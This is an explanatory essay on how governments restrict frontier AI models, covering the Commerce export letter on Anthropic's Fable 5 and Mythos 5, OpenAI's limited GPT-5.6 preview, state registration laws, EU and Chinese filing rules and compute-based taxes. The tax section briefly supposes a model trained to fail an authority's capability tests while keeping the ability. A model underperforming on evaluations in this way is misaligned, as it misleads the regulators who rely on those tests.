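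On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked when officials had first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether other public models had the same capability, what would lead Commerce to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the restriction by allowing a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, together with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, the safer model, because Commerce could approve Mythos 5's users by name. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited while the company discussed further partners with the government.

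Lutnick described an exchange in which Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In its own, longer list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work with the testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious bypasses of the safeguards. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation.

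Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, and Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model. Customers got back a slightly less capable Fable 5, although Commerce had issued no rule about what a model may do.

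### Whether using a model is an export

In his letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, Lutnick cited two provisions as authority for it. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses and users in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this choice odd, because Lutnick applied the regulation to nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging.

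A more basic question is what Anthropic would have exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separately considers the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on the company's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees who handle them but not ordinary users.

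A model's answers might count as technology when they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That theory would support controlling those particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and required a licence for all foreign access, even for a student who wanted help with an essay. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to defend such a broad ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

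Access to a model alone is the hardest thing to classify as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user who types a question sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion. The House apparently saw a gap in the law too, because it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

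Commerce could answer that access gives away the technology indirectly, because a foreign developer can use the model's answers for distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the form that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison helps Anthropic less if distillation is easier than reconstructing source code, but it shows that the possibility of copying has not been enough to make the rule apply in the past.

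The day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein wrote that the legal framework was at least plausible on its face and stronger than the one for the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation. The letter's text weakened the legal case. If access to the models does not count as a release, Commerce had no power to stop foreign nationals inside the United States from using them.

A company called Legion Legaltech made this argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. It also argued that the model's output is informational material, which another statute protects from sanctions under the President's emergency economic powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, so a court may never need to decide. Anthropic would have faced a further obstacle if it had sued, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative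 Procedure Act, which Anthropic had relied on against the Pentagon. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but that is usually harder. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing.

### Requests without an order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to powerful models, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according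 to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which itself comes before the public launch. A developer that used the whole period and then ran a two-week preview would release its model to the public more than six weeks after the model was ready. Developers may also struggle to predict whether the framework will cover their models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

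Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause gives developers limited protection. It prevents an agency from citing that section as the source of a licensing power, but it does not forbid an agency to use a power it already has, and a later section expressly preserves the authority that other laws grant to agencies. Commerce could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is close to a description of preclearance.

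The government used a request instead of a letter for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit the first release to a small set of partners while the offices built the new framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 did not cross the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework.

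OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over which companies took part. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But according to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Under Altman's description, OpenAI needed permission for each sale, much as it would under an export licence, except that American customers needed approval too.

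OpenAI called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case, Fortune (2026) reports. It also said publicly that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. Altman told employees that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

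Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models commit to monitor the models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also appoints no government auditor and prescribes no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

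None of these commitments makes a developer wait for the government before releasing a model, so the accord restricts capabilities much less than the GPT-5.6 request did. It could still matter later, because a developer that breaks a public promise about its safeguards gives officials a ready justification for using a power such as an export letter. The signatories also accepted that Congress or an agency might eventually make the measures law.

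### When a request becomes a condition

A request is voluntary only if the company can refuse without being penalized. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and then received an order. Any developer could take that sequence as a warning, whether or not officials intended one. In July Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. After that answer, a developer would have good reason to treat the 30-day review as a condition of release.

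A developer may agree to delay a release even when the legal basis for the power behind the request is doubtful. Suppose a two-week delay costs a developer $50 million, while a shutdown after launch would cost it $300 million. The developer does better to accept the delay if refusing carries more than a one-in-six chance of a shutdown. Even if the company would probably win in court a year later, that hardly changes the calculation, because it would lose its customers in the meantime.

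This doesn't prove that fear of a letter explains OpenAI's decision. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. Developers also stage releases for their own reasons. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model only to selected partners because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. But Altman spoke to Lutnick two days before the preview, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not under limits this severe. OpenAI probably wanted some kind of preview, and the government probably made it smaller.

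In the coercion cases described earlier, courts consider whether someone could reasonably understand an official's words as a threat. A developer that wants good relations with the government has little reason to bring such a case, and it would struggle to win one after publicly calling its cooperation voluntary. Its customers lose access but have no order to challenge. A protective statute that forbids licensing "requirements" would have the same gap unless it also covered requests backed by a power the government has not used.

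### A direct power to block a release

Congress could instead give the government explicit power to block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating such a bill. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

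Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe models, even though it lost its own models in June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such a power earlier that month, to be used "in light of third-party assessment" and with protection against political favouritism. The company would also benefit from a law that bound its competitors equally. The table compares the June letter with the protections a statute could provide.

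| | The June letter | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Took effect on receipt, without specific reasons | Written reasons and time to respond, except in an emergency |
| Standard | Unpublished | A published test that applies to every developer |
| Evidence | A government assessment that nobody outside could examine | An independent assessment that the developer can see and answer |
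| Decision | Commerce alone | A named official who must consult the relevant departments |
| Appeal | No ordinary judicial review | A challenge in federal court, as in the Senate draft |
| End | When Commerce chose | A fixed expiry date or stated conditions for release |

These protections would be weaker in practice if judges deferred to the government on security or if the evidence were classified. A direct power would also be stronger than the one Commerce used, because officials could block a model for Americans before launch without pretending to target exports. Commerce had a reason to settle quickly because the letter's legality was doubtful, and a clear statute would remove that reason.

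Defenders of the letter can reply that a statute would be too slow for an urgent risk. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for acting first. If officials believe that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access and decide the technical questions afterwards, because nobody can undo a successful attack. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* points out that capabilities also appear faster than agencies can write rules. Amazon's researchers found something new even though Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government for weeks before the launch.

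That is a good argument for a power that works within hours, but a statute can grant one. In ordinary lawsuits, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Congress could similarly let an official suspend a model immediately, but require written reasons within two days and a hearing within two weeks. The June restriction on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so Anthropic would have had its hearing before Commerce lifted the restriction.

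The argument is stronger when applied to the period before Congress passes a law. Until then, officials who discover a real danger have only their existing powers, and Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no alternative to private, one-off directives. Even after the statute passed, an official who could not meet the new procedure's standard could still send an export letter, unless Congress made that procedure the only way to block a release.

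## Registration that works as a licence

Many laws require a company to file information with the state before it trains or releases a model. This duty may involve only brief paperwork, or it may let an official keep the model off the market. Legislators use words like "registration" and "filing" for both, so readers can't reliably tell from the name what a law does.

### What happens if the state does nothing

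Notification, registration and licensing can be told apart by what happens when a developer submits everything the law lists and the state never replies. Under a notification duty, the developer may proceed, and sometimes may file after the event. Under a registration duty, it has to file first, but a complete filing automatically puts it on the register. Under a licence, it has to wait until an official agrees. An official can therefore stop a model under a licence by leaving the application unanswered, while under the other two systems the official has to do something that the developer can see and challenge.

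The maker of a new medical device in the United States often submits a "premarket notification" to the Food and Drug Administration. It may not sell the device until the agency finds it equivalent to one already on the market, so the notification is in effect an application for a licence. Merger rules fall between simple notification and licensing. Companies planning a large merger notify the federal competition agencies and normally wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead if the agencies have done nothing. If the agencies ask for more information, which can take months to collect, the companies usually have to wait until 30 days after they supply it.

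### How a filing becomes a permission

The clearest sign that registration works as a licence is that an official decides whether to accept the filing. If an office must be "satisfied" with a developer's safety plan, it decides whether the developer may operate. Giving the office no deadline can have the same effect, because the developer has no refusal to appeal while the office is still considering the filing.

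An office that can keep asking for more information can delay a registration decision well past its deadline. Suppose the office has 30 days to decide, the 30 days restart whenever the developer answers a question, and each answer takes ten days. If the office asks four questions, each on the last day, it can delay a model for 190 days without refusing to register it.

An office that can attach conditions to a registration can bargain with the developer, offering to accept the filing if the developer first removes one of the model's abilities. If the office can also revoke the registration, it can keep bargaining after the release, when the developer has customers to lose.

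The power to reject a registration filing matters most when the law also bans operating a model without registration. A rejection then makes it unlawful to operate the model, whereas without the ban it may lead only to a fine or bad publicity. The ban does little harm if everyone who submits the form is registered.

### New York and Illinois

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. From that date, they may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). They must also pay their share of the costs of the new office that runs the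 register.

The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but does not describe its models. The section has no approval step, no waiting period and no power to revoke. A developer that has filed and paid may proceed even if the office never replies, so this is registration rather than licensing.

Two phrases leave room for stricter requirements. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which may be more than the listed items. The developer must also renew it every two years, when a model changes ownership, or after any "material change" to the information in it. At present, a new model doesn't change any of that information. If the office began to require a list of models and their test results, each release could count as a material change and require a new filing. If the office also treated an incomplete statement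 as not filed, it could delay a release.

The office's power to add reporting duties supports this reading, but under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), new duties must serve the act's purposes of safety and transparency. A court might also read the general phrase in light of the company details that follow it. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's limits on indoor smoking. The council had adopted them under a broad power after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on limits of its own. A developer could cite that case if the office used the form to restore the ban on risky models that lawmakers removed from the RAISE Act in 2026.

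The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid costs. That is less than 0.1% of daily revenue for a company with sales of $500 million a year. According to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to send a document the act requires. The disclosure statement may count as such a document.

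A court order would matter more to a large developer than either penalty. The act makes it unlawful to operate without a filing, and an older New York statute lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to give journalists details of how the state would deal with companies that didn't register. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

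Other duties in the act come closer to restricting capabilities. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can penalise them if they don't. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model that fails a certain test, the state can enforce that promise. But the developer chooses what to promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time of release, but it can release the model before anyone has read the report.

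Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The act does not make a developer's continued use of its models depend on the office's view of the summary.

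Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From January 2027, a developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The act follows the same template as New York's, so the filing probably works much the same way.

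The main difference is the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act requires the developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance. If a developer needed a clean audit before each release, the auditor would in effect grant the licence. An annual audit is less restrictive because its date doesn't depend on any release, so a developer could release several models between audits. It could still delay releases if few firms were qualified to do it and a developer held back a model for fear of a bad report.

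### The EU and China

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for the largest general-purpose models, or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer may therefore have to notify before training ends, but it can keep training and release the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission can reject a developer's argument that a particular model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. A rejection doesn't stop a release, but it means the heavier duties apply, including testing for systemic risks, reducing them and reporting serious incidents.

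The Commission has separate powers over models on the market. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers, which took effect in August 2026, can restrict capabilities far more than New York's register can. But the Commission has to use them openly against a particular model, and the developer can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

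On paper, China's system looks like a filing requirement. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply the filing procedure from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. A company files within ten working days of starting its service, and the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has 30 working days to register a complete file or give reasons for not doing so.

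In practice the CAC runs two systems, and only ordinary algorithm registration works as the text suggests. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes that registration as largely a formality, while the filing for large generative models is much harder and involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide for companies entering the market, explains that the full filing applies to models a company has developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself. Applications built directly on a model that has already completed the filing need only a simpler registration.

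The full filing covers services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The tests therefore concern a model's output more than its capability. A technical standard from February 2024 required companies to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. It could refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer. A newer safety standard, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also supports the authorities' filing and testing work. A very capable model could pass these tests, and a company that uses a model only internally doesn't need to put it through them.

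Companies must also display the model's name and its filing or registration number in their products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. App stores can therefore see whether a service has a number, which makes launching without one harder.

| Law | What the developer submits | If the authority does nothing | Features of a licence | Classification |
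|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Company details, renewed every two years or after certain changes | It may proceed once it has filed and paid | Ban on operating unregistered; partly open list of contents | Registration |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Disclosure statement from 2027; independent audit every year from 2028 | It may presumably proceed once it has filed | Statement must be on file | Registration with an audit |
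| EU, AI Act | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold | It may proceed | Further information on request; separate power to withdraw a model | Notification |
| China, filing for generative models | Safety assessment and access for testing | It has to wait | Official testing, repeated rounds, and a number to display | Licence, mainly for content |

### Refusals and delays

New York's register is only a few weeks old, and the office has no stated power to refuse a filing. Illinois has not started. The EU's rule does not require the Commission's approval. China is therefore the only one of the four with a record of delays.

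Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the authorities cleared the first group of models. Some of those five months may have been ordinary development time. In July 2024, the Financial Times reported a clearer case of regulatory delay. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that its model had failed the review the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, so the company asked its peers what to change. The model passed on the second attempt, and the whole process took months.

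Regulators can also delay a filing for reasons unrelated to the model. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had held up an application for AI features that Apple was developing with Alibaba, and that people familiar with the matter blamed trade tensions with the United States. The delay meant the regulator didn't have to issue a refusal, which might have been awkward to justify on those grounds.

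The public hears mostly about applicants that succeeded. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the full filing and 481 applications had registered. The CAC added 72 services and 49 applications for March and April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), which brings the totals to 868 and 530. An older article, Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth*, counts 188 models "approved for commercial release by the government". The CAC's lists show that it approves many models, but they don't show which companies failed, gave up or changed their models to pass, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them.

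### American limits on permits for expression

The US Constitution makes it hard for a government to require permission for speech. The Supreme Court developed most of the rules on this in cases about rallies, films and newspapers, and three of those cases show the requirements a filing rule for AI might have to meet.

*Thomas v. Collins* (1945) concerned a Texas law that required paid union organisers to register and obtain a card before recruiting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of a national car workers' union, came to Texas to give a speech and deliberately didn't register. A court ordered him not to recruit. He spoke anyway and asked a man in the audience to join, and the court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. Texas argued that registration was a formality because officials had to issue the card to anyone who gave the required details. The Supreme Court reversed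 Thomas's conviction by five votes to four, holding that a state generally cannot require people to register before giving a public speech.

A developer could argue from *Thomas* that New York may not require it to file before offering a model's answers, even if the office accepts every filing. New York could credibly reply that the Court also said a state may impose a reasonable identification requirement on someone who goes beyond discussion to "the collection of funds or securing subscriptions". Large AI developers sell subscriptions, and the act requires only companies with substantial revenue to register. The developer's argument would be stronger for a model it published for free.

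In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. The censors conceded that they would have approved the film, but the Court ruled for Freedman because the law let them hold up a film for too long. It held that a censorship system must require the censor to go to court and prove its case, limit any restraint before the court rules to a short fixed period, and ensure a prompt judicial decision. If this test applied to AI registries, a registry that could hold a model's filing indefinitely would fail it.

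These safeguards may not all apply to a rule triggered by computing power. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a permit system for large events in public parks without requiring all of them, because the system regulated the use of the parks and not what people said there. The Court still required clear standards and access to a court. A state could argue that a compute threshold likewise doesn't depend on the content of a model's answers. That argument would be weaker if the office examined those answers before accepting a filing, as the CAC does.

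In the third case, *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city had let its mayor decide who could place newspaper racks on public property, and attach any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The Supreme Court held by four votes to three that a newspaper could challenge such broad discretion without first applying for a permit, because the risk of a refusal might lead it to censor itself. An AI law that let an official refuse any filing that wasn't "in the public interest" would have the same defect. New York's office can decide what information the form requires, but has no stated discretion to refuse a filing.

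The Court limited this kind of challenge to laws closely connected with expression or with conduct commonly associated with it. It contrasted the newspaper racks with building permits, which cities rarely use to censor anyone. A developer would compare its model to a newspaper, while the state would compare a training run to constructing a building. Which comparison fits better might depend on whether the rule applied to training a model or to publishing its answers. Courts have not settled whether either activity is protected speech.

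The closest software case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code that the government treated as an export requiring a licence. In 1999, a federal appeals panel in California held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions, and gave applicants no right to go to court. The panel relied on *Freedman* and *Lakewood*. The full court then withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court ruled, which left the question unsettled. The panel's reasoning depended on source code being expressive, so it might not extend to model weights.

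### The case for registration and the case against it

Supporters argue that a government cannot respond to a dangerous model if it doesn't know who built it. In the findings that the New York State Senate published with the RAISE Act, the legislature accepts that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but calls their disclosures too inconsistent to protect the public. A register also gives the office three contacts at each company, so if a member of the public reports at night that a model is helping someone attack a hospital, the office doesn't need to go through customer service.

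The benefit of the New York register is probably modest so far. It covers only a few companies, all well known, and California requires published frameworks and incident reports without a comparable ban on unregistered operation. The register would be more useful for a large developer that few people had heard of, or for one whose owners were unclear. It also lets the state charge companies for the cost of overseeing them.

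Opponents fear that a register makes later restriction easy, an argument also made against firearms registration. Once a law bans unregistered operation, a legislature can make registration conditional on passing a test by adding one sentence. Before the portal had opened, New York's governor said the state could also require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026) describes the switch as an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control.

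But a kill switch would be a new direct duty, and the state could adopt it without a register. A government that wanted to restrict OpenAI or Anthropic also wouldn't need a list to find them. The register could help officials more by giving them information they can use in other ways. A private company must name everyone who has owned 5% or more of it in the past five years, and an official could use those names to put pressure on the developer through its investors. The office may also, at its discretion, pass incident reports and summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. The act doesn't stop a purchasing agency from dropping a supplier because of a document it receives this way.

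The argument against registration therefore applies most strongly to the ban, the open list of contents and the sharing of reports, and least to the register itself. A legislature can remove most of the risk by changing those three provisions and keeping the register.

### Wording that keeps a filing a filing

A clause for a law like New York's might read:

> A disclosure statement takes effect when the office receives it. It must contain the items listed in this section and no others. The office may identify a missing item within ten business days, and the statement remains in effect if the developer supplies that item within thirty days. The office may not refuse, condition, suspend or revoke a statement. Receipt of a statement does not imply approval of any model.

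The first sentence covers what happens if the state does nothing. Suppose a developer files on Monday 1 March and plans a release on 8 March. If the filing left out the address of a second office, the state has until 15 March to point this out, and the developer then has 30 days to add it. The release goes ahead as planned. Under a law that required a "complete" statement "accepted" by the state office, the same omission could have stopped the release.

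If the law fixes the contents of a registration, only the legislature can update them, which is also the drawback of a fixed compute threshold. As a compromise, the law could let the office add items about the company by published rule, with a chance to comment, but not let it require test results or information about unreleased models. The state could still collect such information through separate reports with their own deadlines, as New York does with its quarterly summaries, as long as the penalty for a late report was a fine and not the loss of the registration.

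The last sentence of the clause protects the state as well as the developer. Without it, a company could advertise its registration as proof of safety, and after an accident the public might blame the office for approving the model. Officials who expect that blame have a reason to start examining filings more closely, even if the law doesn't require it.

The penalty also needs careful drafting, because a clause that protected every statement would benefit a developer that ignored the duty to file or filed false information. The legislature could write "a large developer shall file" instead of "no developer may operate without filing", and set a fine large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. If it wanted to keep the ban as a last resort, it could let a court impose one only after a hearing, only for a deliberate failure to file, and only until the developer filed, so that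 the developer could end the ban without changing its model.

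## Taxes and fees keyed to capability

A capability-keyed tax is a tax or fee where whether a developer owes it, or at what rate, depends on a model's capability or a stand-in such as training compute. A developer that pays can still release its model, but a high enough charge can prevent a release just as a licensing office's refusal can. As of November 2026, no American government is known to have enacted such a tax. The nearest equivalent is a fee in New York's RAISE Act that only large developers above the act's compute threshold will owe.

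### What a government could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options by who would pay, including data-centre operators, chip importers, AI companies and employers. None of its 34 headings mentions training compute or test scores, although those two tax bases follow capability most closely.

A tax based on test scores would come closest to taxing capability because the scores measure what a model can do, but developers could easily manipulate them. A developer that owed more for a higher score would have a reason to train its model to fail the tax authority's questions while keeping the ability available to customers. The authority would have to keep the questions secret, and then defend a large tax bill based on a test that the taxpayer couldn't inspect.

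Training compute is simpler to tax because developers already count it, but taxing it would encourage distillation and extra computing at the time of use, both of which already make training compute a weaker indicator of capability. A threshold that only triggers reporting duties affects developers near it, whereas a tax on each operation gives every developer above the threshold a reason to do less of its work in training.

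Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and many developers set their prices per token. A tax based on the number of tokens would track use rather than capability, since a cheap model that sorts customer emails may process far more tokens than a powerful one that a few chemists use. A tax on the tokens' value would follow capability somewhat better, because stronger models usually cost more per token. A fixed charge per token would become a larger share of the price as prices fall. Token prices have fallen roughly 200-fold a year for two years, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. At that pace, a charge of $1 per million tokens would go from 10% of a $10 price to 2,000% of a five-cent price in a year. The prices of the newest models have presumably fallen more slowly, so a fixed charge would weigh most heavily on old, weak models.

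A tax on a developer's revenue would miss a powerful model that the developer uses only internally. Data-centre electricity is easy to meter, but a tax on it would also fall on video streaming and file storage.

### One rate, two designs

Suppose a government charges $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP of training compute above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP exceeds the threshold by 2 × 10^26, or 200 units of 10^24, so the developer owes $200 million. A second design charges the same rate on all of a run's compute once the run exceeds the threshold.

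| Size of the run (FLOP) | Tax on the excess only | Tax from the first operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 exactly | $0 | $0 |
| Just above 10^26 | Almost $0 | $100 million |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | $30 million | $130 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $150 million |
| 3 × 10^26 | $200 million | $300 million |

Suppose that each additional 10^24 FLOP earns a developer $3 million after computing costs. Under the first design, the developer keeps $2 million of that, so it has no reason to stop at the line. Under the second, a developer that planned a run of 1.3 × 10^26 would earn $90 million by crossing the line but owe $130 million, so it stops just below. It would break even at 1.5 × 10^26, where the extra earnings and the charge would both be $150 million. No developer with these returns would choose a run between the line and that point. The second design therefore caps the runs of medium-sized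 developers and charges the largest, which can afford to go well beyond the line.

The jump could also discourage safety work. If later training counts towards the total, a developer at 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP that finds a dangerous flaw and uses another 10^24 FLOP to fix it would owe $100.5 million. Under the first design it would owe $500,000.

A tax can raise money, deter an activity or in effect prohibit it, depending on how large the tax is relative to the activity's value. Suppose ten developers each plan a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and would otherwise stop at the tax threshold. Crossing the threshold is worth $100 million to the first developer, $200 million to the second, and so on up to $1 billion. A tax of $50 million per run stops nobody and raises $500 million. A tax of $550 million stops five of the runs and raises $2.75 billion from the other five. A tax of $1.1 billion stops all ten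 and raises nothing. The middle tax raises the most money even though it prevents half of the runs, so revenue alone doesn't show that a tax is harmless.

The $200 million tax in the first example would be heavy but probably not prohibitive for a rich developer. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 208 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour would cost $417 million, and the tax would increase that cost by about half.

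### The proposals in Congress

Most of the bills and plans from 2025 and 2026 aim to raise money by taxing sales or electricity. The table lists the main ones. The bills will lapse if they don't pass by January 2027.

| Proposal and sponsor | Base and rate | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044 (Casar) | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher; rates rise with unemployment | Public jobs | Introduced August 2026, referred to committees |
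| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825 (Sanders) | Half of the company's equity | Payments to the public, and services such as health care | Introduced June 2026, referred to the Finance Committee |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102 (Salinas) | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres above 1 megawatt | Housing, public land, infrastructure | Introduced August 2026 |
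| Data-centre tax plan (Wyden) | Tax on operators' gross receipts | Help for displaced workers suggested | Draft proposal, August 2026 |
| Data-centre energy tax (Warren) | Rises with energy use | Investment in workers | Proposal in a magazine article |

Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes the Salinas and Wyden plans and a bill from Senator Mark Warner that would end a tax break for data-centre investment. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" does not specify what form the tax would take. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, quotes the senator's principle: "the bigger the data center, the more they pay".

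The Salinas tax would hardly affect a decision to train a large model. If each chip with its cooling uses 1.4 kilowatts, the run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 292 million kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be $2.9 million, under 1% of the computing cost in the example.

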